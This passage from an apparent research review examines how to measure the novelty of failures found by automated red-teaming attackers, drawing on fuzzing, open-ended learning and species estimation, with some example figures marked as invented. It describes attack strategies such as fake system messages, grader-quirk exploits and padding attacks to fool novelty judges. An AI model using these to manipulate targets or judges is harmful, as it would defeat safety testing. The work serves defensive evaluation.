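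A simple example shows why more targets could help. Suppose there are four cooking assistants, each vulnerable to a different one of four strategies. An attacker that always uses the same strategy succeeds a quarter of the time. One that first identifies the assistant and then picks the matching strategy can succeed every time. Rewarding success is then enough to favour knowing all four strategies, without a bonus for novelty.

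The incentive disappears if one strategy works on every assistant, or if the attacker can't tell the assistants apart and so has to use whatever works most often. *GPT-Red* addresses the first problem by including targets that are robust to different kinds of attack, and the second by letting the attacker test drafts. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained alongside a target had to write a single message without testing it first. The researchers suggest that a more varied pool of targets might help attacks work on other models and make the trained target more robust.

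The direct evidence for the benefit of many targets comes from an early run against nine targets. OpenAI tried the attacks that succeeded on each target against the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual targets. But no target was repaired during the run, so the result doesn't show what repairs contribute. It also shows more clearly that attacks varied between targets than that they varied against any one target.

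OpenAI judged variety within a single task by reading the attacks, and described them as strongly diverse even when the goal and setting were the same. It does not report a count of strategies, a diversity score, or how many attacks its researchers read. The published examples are somewhat varied. Besides the imitated reasoning, one attack is disguised as an instruction from a testing system and another as an error message about a missing step in a software build.

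Other details suggest that individual runs did narrow. To build its tests for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used one attacker run that had specialised in imitating the target's reasoning, another in fake system messages, and a third in short prompts with odd formatting. Some of the variety in OpenAI's collection of attacks may therefore come from pooling runs that each specialised in a different strategy.

The effect on the target is indirect evidence that GPT-Red's attacks were varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspected that narrow attacks had left their target weak against unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted between half and 89% of attacks in several held-out tests. One of these tests covered agentic coding, which OpenAI had excluded from this training. These results would be surprising if GPT-Red's attacks had all used one trick. But GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models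 in many ways, and the paper doesn't compare it with a version trained without those attacks.

Scale may explain some of the difference from the smaller studies. GPT-5.5 probably knew many more strategies before training than a model with 14 billion parameters, and it trained on a very wide range of tasks, whereas Tava's attacker trained on the same 96 requests throughout each run. The measurements also differ. Tava calculated how much variety the attacker had lost, while OpenAI mostly looked for variety in the attacks that remained. An attacker could lose a third of its original variety and still produce attacks that look varied to a reader.

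How varied an attacker looks also depends on when its attacks are sampled. An attacker might use only one strategy at a time but work through twenty as the target learns to resist each in turn. A sample from the end of training would look narrow even though the full record would contain twenty strategies. The dips in OpenAI's success curves are consistent with this pattern. Tava's runs are not, because framings based on fiction or hypothetical situations became steadily more common.

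Yun and colleagues kept finding new attacks with one target at a time, probably because they reset their attacker after each repair. An attacker that continues from its narrowed state may rarely write anything outside its usual strategy, so it has few chances to find others that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a related problem with the target. When both models started untrained, the target quickly dominated because resisting weak attacks was easier than inventing strong ones.

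### When a repair cannot work

Even a good repair cannot remove a reward that comes from the judge's mistakes. In an example from *GPT-Red*, the target must not use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, having learned that the grading program would count the characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases.

If novelty is defined by repairs, a mistake like this causes the same problem as the noisy television. A target that answers sensibly in Chinese has nothing to repair, so the attack keeps working and keeps counting as new. This stops only if the target learns the grader's quirk, for instance by refusing to write Chinese. GPT-5.6 did much better than GPT-5.1 on a benchmark of these edge cases, but some of that improvement may come from quirks it had learned.

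Repairs can mislead in other ways. If the training blocks only the exact wording of old attacks, a paraphrase counts as new. If it makes the target refuse everything about soup, it hides a real second failure whose cause nobody has found. And if training in a new repair undoes an old one, an old attack counts as new again. Rewarding the target for finishing its original task, as OpenAI does, discourages blanket refusals but does not solve the other two problems.

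### Asking a model what is interestingly new

Another option is to have a language model judge whether a finding adds anything. The idea comes from research on open-ended learning, in which agents keep taking on new tasks. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent rewarded for progress can keep progressing forever on trivial variations, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different patterns. They argue that agents tend to exploit hand-written formulas for interestingness, and that a language model has already learned from human writing what people find interesting.

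The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The tasks included 15 that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could not do. Each boring task repeated an interesting one several times, such as collecting wood five times. GPT-3 received a few examples of good choices and a list of the tasks the agent already did well, then sorted the rest as interesting or boring. The program multiplied the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

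The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. It includes a second set of experiments in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, for which GPT-4 did the sorting. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | Learning progress and interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
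| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Removing the distractions even helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks. In another Crafter test, the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and the filter still gave a clear improvement. This result is the closest to red teaming, since a filter that recognises synonyms should also recognise some rewordings of an attack. But the synonyms came from a fixed list, so the experiment didn't test the filter against a system that was learning to write tasks that would fool GPT-3.

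Later systems use the same judgment to build an archive. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) replaces Go-Explore's hand-made cells with GPT-4, which reads the archive and decides whether a new state is "interestingly new", meaning relevant to the task or a possible step towards something else. In larger environments, the program instead stores everything first and asks GPT-4 what to remove. The archive can then keep discoveries that nobody had planned a cell for.

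On an arithmetic puzzle, the method solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, on average 70.8% faster than an ordinary systematic search. GPT-4 also chose which state to return to and what to try next, so we can't tell from this comparison how much its judgments about novelty helped.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) ask a model to invent interesting tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for them. A check then compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting. When the researchers removed both the request for interesting tasks and this check, the tasks were less varied, as measured by embeddings. They report the difference as statistically significant, but an exact version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with only three runs per method. In one published run with trained robots,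 the check rejected only one of 23 tasks, so most of the benefit may come from asking for interesting tasks.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) is closer to red teaming because one model explores what another can do. The exploring model proposes tasks for GPT-4o and keeps those it judges interestingly new. After 5,000 proposals, it still judged about 20% of them new, which the paper takes as a sign that GPT-4o had more abilities left to find. But the rate would also stay at 20% if nothing new remained and the judge wrongly accepted one repeat in five.

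### Do people agree with these judgments?

The published agreement figures mostly concern other questions:

- Fifty people agreed with the success checks in *OMNI-EPIC* 72.7% of the time. They judged whether the robot had completed its task, not whether the task was interesting.
- In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, people found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their scores for the answers matched the automated scores well (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), though less well on very difficult tasks. Neither figure measures novelty.
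- In *OMNI*, the language model performed almost as well as an ideal filter. The researchers had built that filter themselves, along with the boring tasks it was meant to exclude, so the result shows agreement with their own rules.

The best available guide is therefore Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's work on ordinary text, in which GPT-4o agreed with trained raters on about four fifths of comparisons of how varied the text was. We still don't know how well a model would recognise a new failure mode, which is harder to judge and something experts might disagree on.

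Agreement on ordinary examples would also be weak evidence of how well the judge handles examples written to win its approval. Wen and colleagues' attackers lowered GPT-4o-mini's similarity rating to almost zero while keeping the same underlying strategy. An attacker trained to manipulate language models might also include text that persuades the judge its attack is original. If the program uses embeddings to retrieve similar attacks for comparison, as Faldor and colleagues do with tasks, padding an attack could also keep the program from retrieving earlier copies for the judge to see.

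One precaution would be to hide the attack and show the judge only a record of what the target did. The attacker could still influence the target's replies, but it could not address the judge directly. However, the judge would lack the information to recognise a new cause. With the conversation hidden, a recipe that leaked because the assistant had forgotten its instructions would look the same as one that leaked in a bedtime story.

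## How can one tell whether a run has found new failures?

After a run, the developer has many reported successes but still needs to work out how many separate flaws the target has. Neither the attack success rate nor a diversity score measures this. An audit after the run can give a better estimate because it can use checks that are too slow for a training reward. People can read the replies, and researchers can repair the target to see which attacks fail after the same repair. Software testers have worked on the same problem for years, and their experience shows that automatic counts can be badly wrong.

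### What software testers learned from counting crashes

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and saving the ones that crash it. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so testers sort the crashes automatically. AFL, a popular fuzzer, counts a crash as unique if the program took a step in the code that it had taken in no earlier crash, or skipped a step that it had taken in every earlier crash. Stack hashing instead groups crashes that have the same few functions at the top of the call stack, the list of functions active when the program crashed.

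In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues checked both methods against actual bug fixes. They counted two inputs as triggering the same bug if a single minimal fix stopped both from crashing the program. They fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool for C++ programmers, because its developers had since fixed most of its bugs. Then they built 812 later versions and ran all 57,142 saved crashing inputs on each, to see which code change stopped each crash.

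| Way of counting | Count | Compared with the number of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| AFL's unique crashes | 57,044 | about 6,300 times |
| Stack hashes | 595 | 66 times |
| Bug fixes | 9 | – |

(The first figure leaves out 98 inputs that still crashed the newest version.)

Three of the nine bugs caused 98% of the crashes. Every run found those three, but no run found all nine. Stack hashing also grouped different bugs together, with about 16% of the hashes belonging to more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have missed that bug.

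The error can also distort comparisons between tools. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, saved far more "unique" crashes than AFL, a highly significant difference. It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). Comparing two attackers by their number of distinct attacks could mislead in the same way. The figures come from one program, but the overcount is so large that some error in the matching would hardly matter.

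Sorting has improved since then. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) computes embeddings of crash records, such as the list of active functions, and groups crashes with similar embeddings. The method was tested on more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. In the table, purity is the share of crashes that belong to the main bug in their group, so it falls when a method merges different bugs. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the main group for their own bug, so it falls when a method splits one bug across several groups. Both are averages over the programs, and the group counts are sums of the published figures for each program.

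| Method | Groups | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack hashing | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Igor (compares simplified paths through the code) | 40 | 78% | 83% |
| DeFault (compares the blocks of code linked to crashing) | 28 | 82% | 97% |

Igor's total of 40 groups is close to the 50 real bugs only because it merged some bugs and split others. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the groups are right. For one program, GPTrace made 22 groups for eight bugs. With either of two other embedding models, it put all eight into a single group.

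When a language model fails, it produces no list of active functions, so sorting attacks by their text relies on weaker evidence than these methods used.

Current practice still relies on such shortcuts when speed matters. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on how many distinct crashes they can cause. A crash counts only if it produces the same signature (the type of fault and up to three function names) in three runs. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one defect can produce several signatures, but consider it impractical to trace the cause of every crash by hand. They also avoid comparing programs before and after a fix, because the result would depend on whether the fix was correct and complete. Comparing a language model before and after a repair raises the same problem.

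Even a bug with an official vulnerability number may not matter much. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, checked 339 such numbers that 35 papers had claimed. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%, while 11% were invalid. Most of the rest were not yet public.

### From 1,000 successes to four failure modes

Suppose a run against the cooking assistant reports 1,000 successes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

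| Step of the audit | What is left |
|---|---|
| The training judge reports failures | 1,000 successes |
| A judge that played no part in training agrees | 600 successes |
| A program removes padding and near-duplicates | 240 attacks |
| People read the replies and accept them | 180 attacks |
| Labellers sort them by strategy and outcome | 14 groups |
| Repair tests merge the groups | 4 failure modes and 5 leads |

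The audit starts by resending every attack several times, because the target's replies vary. An attack that works one time in three still exposes a real failure, so the audit records the success rate instead of discarding the attack. A second judge then scores the replies. It may share some of the first judge's mistakes, so people also read a random sample of 100 replies that it confirmed and 100 that it rejected. They include rejected replies because a judge may fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure. If they find real failures in 80 of the confirmed replies and 5 of the rejected ones, that suggests 480 real failures among the 600 confirmed successes and another 20 among the 400 rejected ones. With a sample this small, the true number among the confirmed successes could easily be anywhere from about 430 to 520.

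The next step is to remove copies. Tava counts two attacks on the same request as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is above 0.95. Padding can push copies below any such threshold, so the program first shortens each attack by deleting one sentence at a time and keeping the deletion if the attack still works. This removes the questions about Jupiter and umbrellas. The program then keeps one attack from each set of near-duplicates and records how many successes it represents.

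That leaves 240 attacks, few enough for people to read every reply. They reject 60, which represent 120 of the successes. The other 180 represent 480 successes.

Labellers then sort these attacks by strategy, such as a story or a translation, and by outcome, such as a leaked recipe or a leaked price list. They should be free to add a label when nothing fits. *AutoPI* has two useful rules for this step. It labels every attacker's successes after the run with the same procedure, based only on the text, so an attacker gets credit only for techniques that appear in its attacks. It also compares attackers at an equal number of successes, because larger samples cover more techniques. *AutoPI* acknowledges a risk of circularity, since its attacks and labels come from the same taxonomy.

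A run can produce more groups of successful attacks without finding more kinds of failure. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) grouped the successful attacks from two versions of one attack generator. The version with more successes produced 24 groups and the other 14, but the 24 were mostly finer divisions of a similar range of harms. Each group needed at least 15 attacks, so having more successes could create more groups even if none of the failures were new. This minimum also hides rare failures, because one that appears fewer than 15 times cannot form a group.

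*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for red teaming AI agents, instead counts the combinations of risk category and strategy that produced at least one success. The count kept rising as the system generated more samples. But people chose the categories in advance, and nobody tested whether successes in different combinations had different causes.

### Repair one group and test the others

Nine of the 14 groups in the example have enough attacks to test their causes. For each of the nine, the researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the target to refuse half of the group's attacks, with ordinary requests and helpful answers mixed into the training data. They then try the held-out half of every group on that copy. This is the closest equivalent to checking which crashes a single fix stops. The table gives invented results for three of the groups.

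| Fine-tuned to refuse | Stories that still work | Translations that still work | Long conversations that still work | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Direct questions it already refused | 80% | 80% | 85% | 2% |
| Stories | 5% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Translations | 15% | 5% | 80% | 2% |
| Long conversations | 75% | 80% | 5% | 2% |

Training on either the story attacks or the translation attacks also stops the other group, so the two probably exploit the same gap. The long-conversation attacks still work after either round of training, so they count as a separate failure mode. Repeating this test for all nine groups reduces them to four failure modes. The five remaining groups contain only one to three successes each. They remain leads, and a person or a new search could try to produce more attacks of each kind.

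Three checks keep the test honest:

- The repair has to stop the held-out attacks from its own group as well as those in the training data.
- The target must still answer harmless requests, including requests for ordinary bedtime stories.
- The second row is a control, like a placebo in a medical trial. It measures how much any training in refusal helps, and only an effect clearly beyond it counts.

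A fix to a computer program changes particular lines of code, whereas fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour much more widely. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a guard model on known jailbreaks also blocked many jailbreaks of other kinds, with only a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. A repair can therefore also block attacks with a different cause. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of failures for measuring the side effects of repairs, leaves out borderline replies because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Auditors could likewise run their repair tests on the clearest failures first.

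The closest published evidence comes from Yun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The table gives the share of each attacker's attacks that the fine-tuned targets resisted, averaged over four targets with three runs each. The "prompted attacker" imitated a few examples, and the original targets already resisted 98% of its attacks.

| Fine-tuned on attacks from | Success-only attacker | Novelty-rewarded attacker | Flow network | Active Attacks |
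|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| Prompted attacker | 28% | 51% | 19% | 17% |
| Success-only attacker | 100% | 83% | 63% | 45% |
| Novelty-rewarded attacker | 87% | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| Flow network | 93% | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Training the target on the novelty-rewarded attacks stopped all of them, but about half of the attacks from Active Attacks still worked. The novelty-rewarded attacker had evidently not exposed some of the target's weaknesses well enough for training to repair them.

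The novelty reward also seems to have added little. Attacks generated with it protected the targets against the flow network and Active Attacks about as well as those from the attacker trained on success alone (61% and 51%, compared with 63% and 45%). One would expect a clearer advantage if the reward had led to many additional failure modes.

This comparison needs care for two of the targets, where the spread of the results suggests that one in three novelty-rewarded attackers found almost nothing that worked, which would make its attacks poor training material. The other two targets, Llama and Mistral, also show no consistent advantage. On Llama, the success-only attacks gave better protection against both stronger attackers. On Mistral, the novelty-rewarded attacks protected better against the flow network and equally well against Active Attacks.

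The prompted attacker serves as an unplanned placebo control. Its attacks exposed hardly any failures, yet training on them raised resistance to the novelty-rewarded attacks from 18% to 51% on average, and from 7% to 97% on Llama. Much of the apparent transfer between attackers could therefore be a general increase in caution. Yun and colleagues also compared whole sets of attacks, each of which may contain several failure modes. Their table shows that this kind of test is practical, but not how many separate causes the failures have.

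### How much is still undiscovered?

An audit can also estimate how often the attacker would find something new if it kept going. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does this with a simple ratio:

chance that the next find belongs to an unseen group ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of groups that contain exactly one find. The formula works because any find, had it come last, would have been new only if no other find belonged to its group. This is true for a fraction f₁/n of the finds.

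Böhme (2018) brought this method to software testing in *STADS*. It comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In software testing, each test input corresponds to an animal, and the program's behaviour on that input determines the species. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample carry the information about undiscovered species.

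The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a group. In the example, 480 successes passed the audit. Suppose 120 of the 180 distinct attacks occurred only once, and three of the 14 groups contain a single success.

| What counts as a group | Seen once | Finds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distinct attack | 120 | 480 | 25% |
| Each combination of strategy and outcome | 3 | 480 | 0.6% |
| The same combinations, after discarding copies | 4 | 180 | 2.2% |

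Groups that are too fine inflate the estimate because every rewording looks like a new species. In the extreme case, if every attack forms its own group, the estimate stays at 100% however long the search runs. The last row contains a subtler mistake. Repeats are the evidence that the attacker has begun to exhaust its finds, so the calculation has to use the number of successes before the program removes copies. (One group had two copies of a single attack, which is why four groups now appear to have been seen once.)

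The ratio also assumes that each find is an independent draw from the same source. An attacker in training breaks this assumption because its earlier results change what it writes next. A novelty reward can discourage it from returning to a group, which leaves many groups with one member and makes the estimate too high. An attacker that has settled on one strategy keeps producing repeats, so the estimate approaches zero even when the target still has failures that a different attacker could find.

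Böhme tested the estimate on AFL, which also adapts its search to what it has found. Over six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. This may not hold for attackers trained with reinforcement learning, because training can shift everything an attacker writes. It would be safer to stop training and calculate the estimate from a fresh sample of the fixed attacker's output. That estimate would cover only what this attacker would find next, not all of the target's failures.

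According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), when a run finds no failures, the estimate still gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. If a fixed attacker drew 10,000 harmless replies and only three kinds of behaviour occurred exactly once, the bound would be about 0.03% per attack. This is weaker assurance for security than it may seem, because a failure that a random search would meet once in 100,000 attempts can work every time for someone who knows how to trigger it.

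The estimate counts a group as known after a single example, so it counts the five leads as known too early. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the same reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems by requiring a minimum number of examples for each situation. A red team could similarly estimate the probability that its next success will fall in a group that is still too small to test.

### Do more varied attacks lead to better repairs?

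If a novelty reward uncovers more failures, a target trained on the resulting attacks should resist more attacks from other sources. Zhao and colleagues tested this by collecting attacks from DiveR-CT, from the curiosity method and from an attacker trained on success alone. They paired each attack that the judge had scored above 0.5 with one of 50 stock refusals, then mixed these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers in a 1:2 ratio. They fine-tuned three copies of the original GPT-2 target on each mixture.

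All the fine-tuned models resisted three outside collections of attacks better than the original did. Those trained on DiveR-CT's attacks did best, followed by those trained on attacks from the curiosity method and then from the success-only attacker. Scores on four tests of general ability mostly did not drop.

This is useful evidence that varied attacks can make better training material. It goes beyond a diversity score because the outside attacks came from people and programs unconnected to the reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiveR-CT did better because it covered a broader range of attacks, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The result doesn't identify any new failure mode, and it could arise without one, since many rewordings of the same few attacks may teach a model to recognise those attacks more reliably.

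The judge's mistakes are another possible explanation. If the judge wrongly flagged the reply to a harmless question, that question became an example of something to refuse. Many varied questions like this could make the model generally more cautious, which would look like progress on tests that contain only harmful requests. The ordinary instructions in the mixture work against this, but none of the four ability tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

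The ranking also seems at odds with Yun and colleagues' results, where novelty-rewarded attacks gave little more protection than success-only ones, but the experiments differ in their targets, novelty rewards and test attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. A repair test could show more precisely what the extra variety contributes. Researchers would leave one group of attacks out of the training mixture, replace it with more examples from the other groups, and check which outside attacks begin to work again. If leaving out the stories, for example, makes no difference, the other groups already covered the failures the stories had exposed.
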